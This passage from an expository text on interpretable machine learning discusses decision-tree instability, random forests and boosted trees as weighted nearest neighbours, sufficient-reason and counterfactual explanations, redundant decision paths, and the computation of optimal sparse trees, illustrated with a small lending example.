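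The examples in a leaf may have little control over a tree's prediction. Su and colleagues looked for flip sets among the examples in each test input's leaf, and retrained the tree to check them. They found one for only 12.0% of inputs on the toxicity task and 3.2% on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, with median sizes of 24 and 89 examples. The search for *k*-NN flip sets succeeded on every input. The tree search did not cover examples outside the leaf, so flip sets may have existed there. Someone who contests a tree's prediction by challenging the examples in the leaf may therefore be challenging the wrong ones.

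CART chose its tests to make the leaves unanimous, so the leaf's 4–0 vote is less convincing than it looks beside the nearest neighbours' 2–1. If CART splits for long enough, it will produce unanimous leaves even from random labels, unless some examples with different labels have identical features. It is more informative to run past cases that the tree did not learn from through the same tests, and report how many of those in the applicant's leaf defaulted.

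### Small changes in the data, different trees

Removing borrower 5 moved one threshold. If the lender also removes borrower 6, a single test, whether debt is at most 4.6, separates the remaining borrowers perfectly. The tree no longer tests income, and its first threshold is almost twice its original value. Greedy growth makes such changes likely, because a small change in the data can alter which of two similarly good splits the algorithm chooses, and every later split depends on that choice.

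*Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) reports the same behaviour on real data, where removing a random 2–3% of the training examples could produce a quite different tree with almost the same test error. Breiman's explanation is that many models are nearly equal in error, a premise Rudin's theory also relies on, so a slight disturbance can move the algorithm from one to another. *Boosted decision trees* (2022), a review of their use in physics, adds that the different trees perform equivalently when the training sample is large enough, but can vary greatly when it is small.

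Bertsimas and Digalakis measured how much a decision tree changes with more training data, using records of patients with sarcoma, a type of cancer. They grew one tree from half the training data and another from all of it. The first had four levels of tests and used five features, while the second had two levels and used two features. They compared the trees by matching each path in one with a path in the other and adding up the differences in feature ranges and labels. The distance between the two trees was 11.2% of the maximum possible for trees of that depth. This is a large difference for this measure, since shifting a tree's thresholds at random by an average of 50% gave a distance of about 12.5%.

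They also propose a way to choose a more stable tree. The method grows many trees from resampled versions of the early data and of the full data, then picks a full-data tree that is accurate and, on average, close to the early trees. On the sarcoma data, the trees chosen this way before and after the new data arrived used the same features and differed only in one threshold, so the distance between them was 0.18%. Across six medical datasets, choosing the most stable tree instead of the most accurate one improved stability by 38% but lowered the average AUC from 0.80 to 0.76. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it.

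Changes to the data smaller than doubling it also matter. *Beyond Point Prediction* (2026) repeatedly divided a health dataset into ten parts and fitted models with one part left out each time, so any two fits within one repetition shared most of their data. The single decision trees always used the same two features, but their other features varied considerably. A tree built to represent a forest of trees used the same seven features every time.

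Trees with different tests may still make the same predictions, so instability in the tests and in the predictions should be measured separately. Rayegan, Li and Menzies (2026), in *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated*, measured both on 127 datasets, mostly about software engineering. They grew 20 trees per dataset with different random seeds and counted the trees as agreeing on a test case if their predictions varied by less than 35% of the spread in the data. With default settings, the trees agreed on 2.9% of 12,700 test cases. Tuning the settings raised this to 13.7%, but the trees' features overlapped about as little as before. These figures are so low partly because each tree learned from only 20 labelled examples by default and 50 after tuning.

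Rayegan and colleagues conclude that nobody should over-interpret the features of a single tree as the explanation of a recommendation, because another run may use other features and produce the same recommendation. The path is still faithful to the lender's tree, which did use debt and income and would have produced a different decision if the applicant had given different answers to its tests. But the path is weak evidence that debt and income cause people to default. Anyone who draws that conclusion should at least regrow the tree on several resamples of the data and check whether the same tests reappear.

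### Forests as weighted neighbours

A random forest reduces instability by combining many trees. Each tree learns from a bootstrap sample (training examples drawn at random, with repeats allowed) and considers only a random selection of features at each split. The forest then takes a vote among the trees or averages their outputs. In Breiman's tests, forests made fewer errors than single trees on all ten datasets. The error rate fell from 12.4% to 3.4% for recognising letters, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% for diabetes. Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and forests an F, because following a vote among 100 trees is "a Herculean task".

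The path is no longer a usable explanation, since 100 trees have 100 paths for each case. The leaf fares better. If a forest averages the label shares in its trees' leaves, its output is still a weighted average of the training labels. With *B* trees, the weight of example *i* for a new case *x* is

$$w_i(x)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{c_{ib}\;\mathbf{1}[\,i\text{ shares a leaf with }x\text{ in tree }b\,]}{m_b(x)},$$

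where *c*ᵢᵦ is the number of times example *i* appears in the sample for tree *b*, and *m*ᵦ(*x*) is the number of examples in the leaf, counting repeats. Chen and Shah call forests adaptive nearest-neighbour methods for this reason.

A forest of three small trees illustrates the calculation. The first tree is trained on all eight borrowers, the second on everyone except borrower 5, and the third on everyone except borrower 3. The third tree's debt threshold is 2.0, which again groups the applicant with borrowers 5 to 8.

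| Borrowers | Label | All eight | Without 5 | Without 3 | Weight of each in the forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | repaid | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 4 | repaid | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 6, 7, 8 | defaulted | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0.17 |

The weights add up to 1, and the borrowers who defaulted have two thirds of the total, so the forest predicts "default". The weights also show that the decision was less clear than the single tree's 4–0 vote suggested. The drawback is that the explanation now has to include seven of the eight borrowers.

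*Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities* (2022) proves a corresponding result for predictions about the training examples. The weights for each example count only the trees that were not trained on it, and they reproduce the forest's predictions exactly. *Localized Uncertainty Quantification in Random Forests via Proximities* (2025) uses the same weights to estimate the uncertainty of individual predictions.

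Real forests spread the weight over many examples. Rosaler, Vamvourellis and colleagues (2023), in *Enhanced Local Explainability and Trust Scores with Random Forest Proximities*, trained a forest to estimate the prices of US corporate bonds from 7,500 past trades. Reproducing a prediction closely took about 500 of those trades on average, and more when the forest only had to predict whether the price would go up or down. A reader can't take in 500 weighted trades the way they can take in four borrowers in a leaf. They have to consider each trade's weight, and no short rule describes what the trades have in common, because different trades share different leaves with the new case. If the explanation shows only the top ten trades, it should state how much of the total weight they carry.

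Rosaler and colleagues summarise the weights in two ways. They plot the weighted distribution of the neighbours' outcomes, which is wide when similar trades had very different results. They also average the forest's errors on the neighbours, using the same weights. This average was 36.7 for one inaccurate prediction and 7.2 for one accurate prediction, compared with 18.3 for the training data as a whole. Across the test data, predictions with higher averages tended to have larger errors. A wide distribution or a high average gives a person a reason to distrust a prediction without reading every example behind it.

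### Boosted trees

Boosting grows trees one after another, with each new tree correcting the errors of those before it. The prediction is the sum of the trees' outputs, and its leaves no longer contain simple averages of labels. For a model that minimises squared error, Brophy and colleagues' general formula for the value of a leaf becomes

$$\theta=\eta\,\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{leaf}}\bigl(y_i-\hat{y}_i\bigr)}{n_{\text{leaf}}+\lambda},$$

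where *y*ᵢ is the label of example *i*, ŷᵢ is the prediction of the earlier trees, η is a small number that limits each correction, and λ reduces the values of leaves with few examples.

An example can affect a case's prediction without ever sharing a leaf with it, because the formula includes earlier predictions. Suppose borrowers 1 and 3 share a leaf in the first tree, and borrower 3 shares a leaf with the applicant only in the second. A higher label for borrower 1 raises the first tree's prediction for borrower 3. This leaves less for the second tree to add, so the applicant's prediction falls as borrower 1's label rises. A list of examples that share a leaf with the applicant would not include borrower 1. Rosaler and colleagues cite a method for calculating exact weights when boosted trees predict a number, but in 2023 they described the problem for classification as unsolved.

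A simpler method, *LeafSim* (Chizzali, 2022), defines the similarity of two examples as the share of trees in which they reach the same leaf. Chizzali applies it to a boosted model of used-car prices. For a common BMW, the 50 most similar cars in the training data had an average similarity of about 80%, and the ten most similar had sold for close to the predicted price. For an electric car, a type that was rare in the data, the scores were below 50% and the most similar cars differed in brand, model and fuel. The low scores were a useful warning, since the model's error rate on electric cars was about three times as high as on other types. But LeafSim only shows which cars the model treats alike, not how it calculated the price. It ignores the size of the leaves and of each tree's correction, and Chizzali acknowledges that giving all trees equal weight may not be the most faithful choice.

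In *Tree Space Prototypes*, Tan, Soloviev and colleagues (2020) use shared leaves to choose prototypes, a few training examples that represent each label, giving more weight to the trees that contribute more to a boosted model's predictions. A new case can take the label of the nearest prototype, so the prototypes form a small nearest-neighbour model. On a breast cancer dataset, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on each label) was 0.94 for a boosted model and 0.95 for three prototypes. On data about a heart procedure, it was 0.70 for the boosted model and 0.69 for 15 prototypes. The comparison probably favours the prototypes somewhat, because the reported figures are the best test results over different numbers of prototypes.

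The nearest prototype is only a post-hoc explanation if the lender shows it beside the boosted model's own prediction. If the lender uses the prototype to make the prediction instead, the applicant can see the one past case that determined the answer, though finding the nearest case still depends on all the trees.

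## Finding the features that are enough for the prediction

A decision path lists every test a case went through, and a list of neighbours includes every feature of each neighbour. Some of those features may have made no difference to the prediction. A loan applicant would usually rather know which facts were enough for the decision and what changes would have altered it. Researchers have defined both kinds of explanation exactly and worked out how hard they are to compute for decision trees and nearest-neighbour models.

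### Sufficient reasons and counterfactuals

A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values fix the prediction, whatever the values of the other features. For a model *f*, a case *x* and a set of features *S*, this means that

$$f(z)=f(x)\quad\text{for every input } z \text{ with } z_i=x_i \text{ for all } i\in S.$$

Many papers call a sufficient reason an abductive explanation. The set of all features is always a sufficient reason, but not a helpful one, so the aim is to find a smaller set. A sufficient reason is minimal if dropping any feature makes it insufficient. It is minimum if no sufficient reason has fewer features.

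Barceló and colleagues illustrate the difference with three yes-or-no features. The training data contains all eight possible inputs, and the model copies the label of the single nearest example, so every input gets its own label.

| Label | Inputs |
|---|---|
| positive | (0,1,1), (1,0,1), (1,1,1) |
| negative | (0,0,0), (0,0,1), (0,1,0), (1,0,0), (1,1,0) |

The input (0,0,0) is negative. All four inputs whose third feature is 0 are negative, so {3} is a sufficient reason for this prediction. Both inputs whose first two features are 0 are also negative, so {1,2} is another. Feature 1 isn't enough by itself because (0,1,1) is positive, and feature 2 isn't enough because (1,0,1) is positive. Both {1,2} and {3} are therefore minimal, but only {3} is minimum.

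We can find a minimal reason by starting with all the features and trying to drop them one at a time, keeping any feature whose removal would allow a different prediction. One pass is enough, because a feature that can't be dropped while many others are fixed still can't be dropped when fewer are fixed. The result depends on the order, though. Trying to drop feature 1 first, then 2, then 3 leaves {3}, while starting with feature 3 leaves {1,2}.

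A counterfactual is an input, as close as possible to the original, that gets a different prediction. For (0,0,0), the closest positive inputs are (0,1,1) and (1,0,1), which change features {2,3} and {1,3} respectively. Each of these sets is a contrastive explanation, a minimal set of features that can change the prediction while the others stay fixed.

Every sufficient reason must include at least one feature from each contrastive explanation, because otherwise the prediction could change while the features in the reason stayed the same. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, use the fact that the minimal sufficient reasons are exactly the sets that have this property and would lose it if any feature were removed. In the example, the contrastive explanations are {2,3} and {1,3}, so the minimal sufficient reasons are {3} and {1,2}.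 A complete list of contrastive explanations therefore determines all the minimal sufficient reasons, and vice versa.

The same definitions work for models that predict a number. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, counts two outputs as the same if they differ by at most a chosen amount. A sufficient reason for a predicted house price could then guarantee that the prediction stays within 1,000 of the original.

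The guarantee covers every combination of feature values, even those that never occur in real life, so a reason may include a feature that matters only for impossible inputs. One of the algorithms that Izza and colleagues propose can use rules about which combinations are possible, and this may shorten the reason.

### Redundant tests on a decision path

The lending tree from the previous section has a redundant test. For someone who owes 40,000 and earns 60,000, the tree predicts "repaid" after two tests, because the debt is above the threshold of 25,000 and the income is above the threshold of 54,000. But the income alone is a sufficient reason, because with a debt below the threshold this person would have reached the other "repaid" leaf.

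The new applicant's path to "default" has no redundant test. Either lowering the debt from 28,000 to 25,000 or raising the income from 44,000 to above 54,000 would change the prediction, so the reason has to include both features. In the original units, the change in debt is the closest counterfactual, because it is 3,000 while the change in income is more than 10,000.

A redundant test can also mislead readers. Izza and colleagues examine a published tree that predicts whether a person will reoffend. One path leads to "yes" for people aged 25 or under who have two or three prior offences and no juvenile crimes. The tree would also predict "yes" if they had committed juvenile crimes, so age and prior offences are sufficient for the prediction. Someone who reads the path could wrongly think that the clean juvenile record counted against the person.

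The shortened explanation still limits the number of prior offences to two or three, although the prediction would also be "yes" for more than three. Izza and colleagues leave removing such unnecessary limits to future work.

### Why some trees must have long paths

Careful training cannot always avoid redundancy. Izza and colleagues prove this with a function of *m* yes-or-no features that equals 1 if at least one of them is 1:

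$$f(x_1,\dots,x_m)=x_1\ \text{or}\ x_2\ \text{or}\ \dots\ \text{or}\ x_m.$$

Consider any tree that computes this function without error, tests one feature at a time and makes no pointless tests. The proof follows the tree down from the root:

1. The root tests some feature. If its value is 1, the output must be 1, and the path ends in a leaf.
2. If the value is 0, the output depends on whether any of the remaining *m* − 1 features is 1. This is the same problem with one feature fewer, so the tree has to test another one.
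3. The argument repeats until only one feature is left. All the others were 0, so the tree must test the last one too.

If the last feature is 1, the path has *m* tests, even though that feature alone is a sufficient reason for the output. Every order of the tests produces a path like this, so with 20 features, one path always has 20 tests when a single feature would be enough.

The theorem describes the worst path, which may be rare. If all inputs are equally common, only one in 2ᵐ follows this path, and the average number of tests is below two. The worst path would be much more common in data where most features are usually 0, such as a list of rare symptoms.

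### How common redundancy is

Tree-learning programs that aim for small, readable trees also produce redundant paths. OSDT, short for optimal sparse decision trees, searches for the tree with the best balance of accuracy and size. Izza and colleagues analyse a tree that the program's developers published for tic-tac-toe. The tree tests whether player x holds particular squares and predicts 1 or 0. Three of its eight leaves predict 0. The table shows what a board must look like to reach each of those three leaves, alongside a board for which the tree predicts 1. A dash marks a square that the path does not test.

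| Does x hold the square? | Centre | Top left | Bottom right | Bottom left | Top right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First leaf predicting 0 | no | no | no | – | – |
| Second leaf predicting 0 | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Third leaf predicting 0 | no | yes | – | no | no |
| The board | no | no | yes | no | yes |

The board's path tests all five squares. But x holds the bottom right corner, which rules out the first leaf, and the top right corner, which rules out the other two. These two squares are therefore a sufficient reason, and the other three tests are redundant. The reason guarantees that the tree predicts 1, but that prediction can still be wrong, since the tree's accuracy was 83%.

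Izza and colleagues report that between 55% and 75% of the paths in such optimal sparse trees are redundant, meaning that they contain at least one unnecessary feature. This range comes from only four published trees, with 29 paths in total, made with OSDT or its more general version, GOSDT. In a table of 24 example trees from books and papers, every tree has at least one redundant path. These include the first example in the 1984 book that introduced CART, where two of the four paths are redundant.

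A larger test gave lower figures. Izza and colleagues trained trees on 67 public datasets with two programs, a commercial tool from the company Interpretable AI and an older program called ITI. On average, 32.1% of the paths were redundant in the Interpretable AI trees and 46.9% in the ITI trees. These paths covered 20.1% and 37.7% of all possible inputs, respectively. The share of real cases could be higher or lower, because some inputs are much more common than others.

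Removing unnecessary features often shortened a path only modestly. The trees from the commercial tool had at most six levels, and on the datasets that the paper tabulates, an average of 17% to 45% of the features in a redundant path were unnecessary. A path with five features would typically lose one or two of them.

Explanations can be shortened more in deep trees. In an ITI tree with 9,969 nodes, one path of 48 tests had a minimal reason of nine features. In another tree, for thyroid disease, a path of 40 tests was reduced to five or six features. Part of this reduction may come from merging repeated tests, because ITI trees sometimes test the same feature several times on one path. A reader may still have to consider both an upper and a lower limit for a feature.

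### How to shorten a path

The algorithm that Izza and colleagues propose for trees uses the method of dropping one feature at a time. The tree makes it quick to check whether a feature is needed:

1. Fix the features on the path to the ranges that the path allows, and leave all other features free.
2. Free one of the fixed features.
3. Go through the tree from the root. Where a test uses a free feature, follow every branch. Where it uses a fixed feature, follow only the branches that agree with the path.
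4. If this search reaches a leaf with a different label, the feature is necessary, so fix it again. Otherwise leave it free.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other features on the path. Those that are still fixed at the end are a minimal reason.

For the tic-tac-toe board, freeing the centre and then the top left corner leads only to leaves that predict 1, so both stay free. Freeing the bottom right corner makes a leaf that predicts 0 reachable, so the algorithm fixes that corner again. The bottom left corner can stay free, but freeing the top right corner leads to a prediction of 0, so only the two right-hand corners remain fixed.

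Each check goes through the tree at most once, so the total time grows with the size of the tree times the number of features. In practice this time was negligible. The trees from the commercial tool took 70 seconds to train on average, and removing the redundancy from all the paths of a tree took 0.06 seconds. It took 0.29 seconds for ITI trees, which were deeper.

The result is a minimal reason, meaning that no feature can be removed from it, but a different reason may have fewer features. For one path of ten tests in a tree for an insurance dataset, Izza and colleagues found 39 minimal reasons with between two and four features. The average was 3.8, so most had four features, twice as many as the shortest.

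Finding the minimum reason for a tree is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size) unless P = NP. Each leaf with a different label gives a set of features that could keep the case out of that leaf, and the reason must include at least one feature from every set. Finding some collection that does this is easy, but because the sets overlap, finding the smallest one may require trying a huge number of combinations.

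Contrastive explanations are easier to list than minimal reasons, whose number can grow exponentially. There is at most one contrastive explanation for each leaf with a different label, so a program can list them all in polynomial time. It can then give the list to a general-purpose solver to look for the minimum reason.

### Feature explanations for nearest neighbours

The same definitions apply to a *k*-NN model, although it has no path to shorten. Barceló and colleagues use the example of black-and-white images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. A model that copies the label of the nearest image correctly classifies one image as a 4. The closest counterfactual changes 13 pixels, which makes the nearest image a 9. These 13 pixels mark the part of the digit's shape that separates this 4 from a 9, whereas someone who saw only the original neighbour would have to compare two whole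 images.

To calculate such a counterfactual from the lending data, suppose the lender copies the label of the nearest borrower, with income and debt in the original units of 10,000. The applicant's nearest borrower is number 3, who earned 5, owed 2 and repaid. The nearest borrower who defaulted is number 6, who earned 3 and owed 4. The points equally far from these two borrowers form the line debt = income − 1. The applicant, at (4.4, 2.8), is on borrower 3's side of it. The closest point on the line is (4.1, 3.1), and just beyond it the prediction becomes "default". The corresponding lines for the other three borrowers who defaulted are farther away, so this is the closest counterfactual. The prediction would change if the applicant earned slightly over 3,000 less and owed slightly over 3,000 more.

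The problem is tractable for Euclidean distance because the boundaries are straight. With more than two features, the boundaries are flat surfaces, which enclose regions where a given set of neighbours determines the label. Standard optimisation methods can find the closest point in each region in polynomial time. They can also check whether a set of features is a sufficient reason, by fixing the values of those features and testing whether any region with the other label contains a point with the same values.

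The results differ for other distances. Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences between feature values without squaring them, and its boundaries have corners. Hamming distance counts how many yes-or-no features differ. The table shows what Barceló and colleagues proved for two labels and odd *k*. "Tractable" means that a polynomial-time algorithm exists for each fixed *k*, and "hard" means that none exists unless P = NP.

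| Task | Euclidean, *k* = 1 | Euclidean, *k* ≥ 3 | Manhattan or Hamming, *k* = 1 | Manhattan or Hamming, *k* ≥ 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the closest counterfactual | tractable | tractable | hard | hard |
| Check whether a set of features is sufficient | tractable | tractable | tractable | hard |
| Find a minimal sufficient reason | tractable | tractable | tractable | hard |
| Find a minimum sufficient reason | hard | hard | hard | hard |

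Finding a counterfactual under Manhattan distance is hard even with one stored example of each label. The proof relates choosing the best features to change to choosing which items to pack in a knapsack of limited capacity. Changing a feature uses up capacity by moving the case away from its original position, and the benefit is that the case gets closer to the example with the other label. The difficulty comes from the number of features, so deleting training examples would not remove it.

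Checking a reason for *k* = 1 is easy under both of these distances. To check whether debt alone is sufficient, we keep the applicant's debt at 2.8 and try the income of each borrower who defaulted. With borrower 5's income of 2, the nearest borrower is number 5, so the prediction becomes "default" and debt isn't sufficient. We only need to try these incomes because moving a free feature to borrower 5's value reduces the distance to borrower 5 by the full amount of the move, and it can't reduce the distance to anyone else by more.

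This shortcut fails for *k* ≥ 3 because the case must then be close to several examples with the other label at once, and matching one exactly may take it too far from the others. For Hamming distance with *k* ≥ 3, finding the minimum reason is probably harder than a typical NP-hard problem, because even checking a proposed answer is hard.

Although the problem is classed as tractable for Euclidean distance, the algorithm can become impractically slow as *k* grows, because it may have to consider every combination of examples that could win the vote. With 500 borrowers of each label and *k* = 1, it has 500 cases to check. With *k* = 5, it has to choose three borrowers who win the vote for the new label and two with the old label who may also be among the voters, which gives about 2.6 trillion combinations. Barceló and colleagues prove that, for counterfactuals, an algorithm that avoids this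 growth is unlikely to exist.

### What solvers manage in practice

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. Marques-Silva argues that many researchers wrongly take it to mean that a problem is unsolvable in practice. One of his examples is the simplex algorithm, a standard optimisation method that can take exponential time but almost never does. Programs for deciding whether a logical formula can be true have also improved greatly over the last two decades, although the problem they solve is NP-hard.

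Barceló and colleagues tested this for nearest neighbours on a laptop, with handwritten digits and random data. They computed closest counterfactuals under Hamming distance with a commercial optimisation program and with a solver for logical formulas. The optimisation program handled larger problems, but it had the advantage of running on eight processor threads, while the logic solver ran on only one. The logic solver also needs a separate constraint for every pair of examples with different labels, so 500 examples of each label produce 250,000 constraints.

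They conclude that computing explanations is practical for hundreds of features and up to a thousand examples. Their introduction gives a more optimistic figure of thousands of examples in under two minutes. Both figures are far below the 60,000 training images in the full digit dataset, and the experiments covered only *k* = 1, so they do not show that a lender with a large customer file and five voting neighbours could get an exact answer. It is also unknown whether a fast algorithm for minimum reasons could guarantee an answer close to the smallest size.

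### Are decision trees still interpretable?

Izza and colleagues conclude from their results that if interpretability means giving short explanations, decision trees "ought not be deemed interpretable". This challenges Rudin's case for using such models in high-stakes decisions. Their paper cites that case as a reason for studying the problem.

The path is still correct, however. Every input that passes the same tests gets the same prediction, so a path is always a sufficient reason, even when it isn't a minimal one. Shortening it is also fast. The paper acknowledges this in its conclusions, where it says that calling trees interpretable is justified because rigorous explanations can be computed efficiently. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether "interpretable" should describe the raw path or the shorter explanation a program can quickly derive from it.

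In a tree with six levels, one or two unnecessary features will rarely stop a person from following the explanation. But they can still give a false impression, as the juvenile record did, and in deep trees they can hide a handful of relevant features among dozens of tests. Anyone who shows paths to people affected by a decision should run the algorithm first.

The shortened reason shouldn't replace the path altogether, because the path records what the tree tested, while the reason gives feature values that guarantee the prediction. The two can have no features in common. Suppose x holds all four corners in the tic-tac-toe example but not the centre. The tree tests the centre, the top left and the bottom left, and predicts 1. The two right-hand corners are also a minimal sufficient reason for that prediction, although the tree never tested them for this board. Izza and colleagues avoid such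 explanations by allowing only features on the path.

A shortened reason is also harder for a person to check. Anyone can follow the five tests on the original board's path to the leaf, but to confirm that two corners are enough, they would have to look at every leaf that predicts 0. A lender could print the whole path and mark the tests that are enough for the prediction, which would keep the record of the calculation and show the applicant what mattered.

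The criticism is harder to answer for nearest neighbours. If each neighbour that votes has hundreds of features, listing them all is much longer than most decision paths. When three or more neighbours vote and the distance is not Euclidean, there is no fast general method for reducing that list to a few features. A lender who wants short feature explanations from such a model may have to use a single neighbour, and then one wrong label can decide the outcome.

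## Training a small tree and what it costs in accuracy

Removing redundant tests shortens an explanation, but the tree behind it may still be larger than necessary. A lender can instead choose a readable size before training and search for the most accurate tree of that size. This takes much more computation than growing a tree greedily. The small tree may also predict less accurately than a model too complex to read, and researchers disagree about how often that happens.

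### Why greedy growing can miss the best small tree

A greedy algorithm chooses each test by how well that test separates the labels on its own, so it can overlook two features that are only useful together. Suppose two switches control a hall light, which is on when exactly one of them is up. Logicians call this relation exclusive or. Someone records the switches and the light on eight occasions, along with whether it was dark outside:

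| Occasion | Upstairs switch | Downstairs switch | Dark outside | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | down | down | no | off |
| 2 | down | down | yes | off |
| 3 | down | up | yes | on |
| 4 | down | up | yes | on |
| 5 | up | down | yes | on |
| 6 | up | down | no | on |
| 7 | up | up | no | off |
| 8 | up | up | no | off |

Splitting on the upstairs switch gives two groups of four, and the light is on in half of each group. The Gini impurity therefore stays at 0.5, and splitting on the downstairs switch doesn't lower it either. Whether it is dark matches whether the light is on in six of the eight occasions, so splitting on darkness lowers the impurity to 0.375. A greedy algorithm therefore tests darkness first, even though the two switches alone determine whether the light is on.

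If each path may have at most two tests, the greedy tree gets two of the eight occasions wrong, while a tree that tests both switches gets them all right. Without a limit, the greedy algorithm tests both switches on each side of its first split. The resulting tree makes no errors, but it has six leaves when four would be enough, and every explanation starts with an irrelevant fact about the weather or the time of day.

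Rudin and colleagues show a similar result on Monk 2, a standard test problem. The CART tree has 16 leaves and a test accuracy of 69.4%. A tree from GOSDT, a program that searches for the best whole tree, has 9 leaves and a test accuracy of 73.2%.

### A price for every leaf

To search for the best tree, a program needs a score for whole trees. The usual score is the error rate on the training data plus a penalty λ for each leaf:

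$$R(T)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\,T(x_i)\neq y_i\,]+\lambda\cdot\text{leaves}(T).$$

Lower scores are better. If λ is 0.01, an extra leaf improves the score only if it corrects more than 1% of the training examples. The table gives the scores of four trees for the hall light at two values of λ.

| Tree | Leaves | Errors | Score, λ = 0.05 | Score, λ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict "off" | 1 | 4 of 8 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
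| Test darkness only | 2 | 2 of 8 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Test both switches | 4 | 0 of 8 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Greedy tree without a limit | 6 | 0 of 8 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The tree that tests both switches is the best possible with the lower penalty, but with the higher one the best tree tests only darkness. An "optimal" tree is optimal for a particular penalty, and too high a penalty can produce a short but misleading explanation. Designers usually try several penalties or size limits and compare the resulting trees on examples held back from training.

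### Searching all the small trees

The number of possible trees is far too large to score them one by one. GOSDT, which Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020) presented in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, avoids most of that work by combining two older techniques. Dynamic programming solves each part of a problem once and reuses the answer. Branch and bound discards groups of solutions that cannot contain the best one. The search works as follows:

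1. Turn every possible threshold into a yes-or-no feature. The eight borrowers in the lending problem give four such features for income and six for debt.
2. Start with all the training examples as one group. The best tree for a group is either a single leaf or a split followed by the best tree for each part.
3. Store the best tree for each group. Testing the upstairs switch and then the downstairs one leads to the same four groups as testing them in the opposite order, so the program has to solve each group only once.
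4. For each unfinished tree, calculate the lowest score it could still reach. If that is no better than the best complete tree found so far, discard it and everything that could grow from it.
5. Stop when no unfinished tree could beat the best complete one, which is then provably optimal.

As an example of step 4, suppose λ is 0.05 and the program has already found the tree that tests both switches, with a score of 0.20. It then considers trees with a finished leaf that predicts "on" whenever it is dark. That leaf is wrong on one occasion in eight, which adds 0.125 to the score. Any such tree has at least two leaves, which add another 0.10. All of these trees therefore score at least 0.225, so the program discards them without building them.

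OSDT, the predecessor of GOSDT, used many of the same bounds but could only optimise accuracy. GOSDT can also optimise measures such as AUC, which are more useful when one label is rare. It also identifies a group by the examples it contains instead of the tests that led to it, so different tests that select the same examples share one stored answer.

Some shortcuts lose the guarantee, such as skipping every threshold that lies between two neighbouring examples with the same label. Lin and colleagues constructed a dataset with two features on which this shortcut lowered the best possible training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%.

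### What NP-completeness means in practice

Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest proved in 1976 that constructing optimal decision trees is NP-complete. They defined the optimal tree as the one with the shortest paths, but finding the most accurate tree within a size limit is also NP-hard, as is finding a minimum sufficient reason.

The difficulty comes mainly from the tree's depth. With *k* yes-or-no features and a depth limit of *d*, an exact search may have to solve on the order of (2*k*)ᵈ groups. For 100 features, that is 40,000 groups at depth 2 and 320 billion at depth 5. If the depth limit is fixed, the number grows only polynomially with the number of features, so an exact search is feasible for shallow trees, which are also easier to read.

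Run times have improved a great deal. In 2021, Rudin and colleagues wrote that the best methods could handle thousands of examples and tens of yes-or-no features in about ten minutes. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) timed a newer dynamic programming method, STreeD, on artificial data. At depth 3, STreeD always finished within minutes, even with 300 features and a million examples. The table shows its run times at depth 4.

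| Yes-or-no features | 10,000 examples | 100,000 examples | 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | seconds | seconds | minutes |
| 100 | seconds | seconds | minutes |
| 200 | seconds | minutes | over 2 hours |
| 300 | minutes | over 2 hours | over 2 hours |

Testing each of 20 numeric features against ten thresholds gives 200 yes-or-no features, which puts many ordinary business datasets near the limit at this depth.

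A tree that a program reports as optimal may not be optimal. *Foundational theory for optimal decision tree problems. I. Algorithmic and geometric foundation* (He, 2025) argues that researchers often prove their bounds correct without proving that the whole algorithm covers every possible tree. The paper reports that two published programs, which were supposed to solve the same problem exactly, returned trees with clearly different scores on the same data. Unless the programs were solving different problems, at least one of the trees was not optimal.

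### Searching only the top of the tree

A faster approach is to search thoroughly for the first few tests and grow the rest greedily. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, justify this by examining large collections of near-optimal trees. The tests near the leaves were mostly the ones a greedy algorithm would have chosen, while those near the root often were not.

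The SPLIT algorithm considers every combination of tests down to a chosen depth and scores each one by completing the tree greedily. It then replaces the greedy parts of the best-scoring tree with optimal ones. The run time is lowest when the thorough search covers about half the levels, so in the experiments with trees of depth 5 it covered the first two. On a dataset of bicycle rentals in Washington, DC, SPLIT took about 10 seconds and GOSDT about 1,000, with similar results on test data. For very small trees SPLIT could be slower than GOSDT, but every method finished those in about a second.

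An even faster version, LicketySPLIT, looks only one test ahead. It tries each feature as the first test, completes each tree greedily, keeps the best first test and repeats the process in both parts of the data. On the rental data this usually took about a second. It would also solve the hall light problem, because once the upstairs switch is the first test, the downstairs switch separates the labels perfectly and the greedy algorithm finds it.

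SPLIT isn't guaranteed to find the best tree, but Babbar and colleagues prove that for any depth limit, there is data on which its tree is almost always right while a greedy tree of the same depth does barely better than guessing. They constructed this data for the proof, so the result doesn't show how well greedy trees usually do.

A stronger model can also save time by guiding the search for a tree. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) uses a boosted model to guess which parts of GOSDT's search are worth exploring. On the COMPAS data and a dataset of credit applications, this version of GOSDT reached a given accuracy faster than Interpretable AI's commercial tool for optimal trees, with similar test accuracy.

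### How much an optimal tree gains over a greedy one

Some earlier studies found that optimal trees were 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate than CART's, while others found that they were less accurate. Van der Linden and colleagues traced the disagreement to the size limits. The studies that favoured optimal trees limited both methods to the same depth, and the others let CART grow much larger trees.

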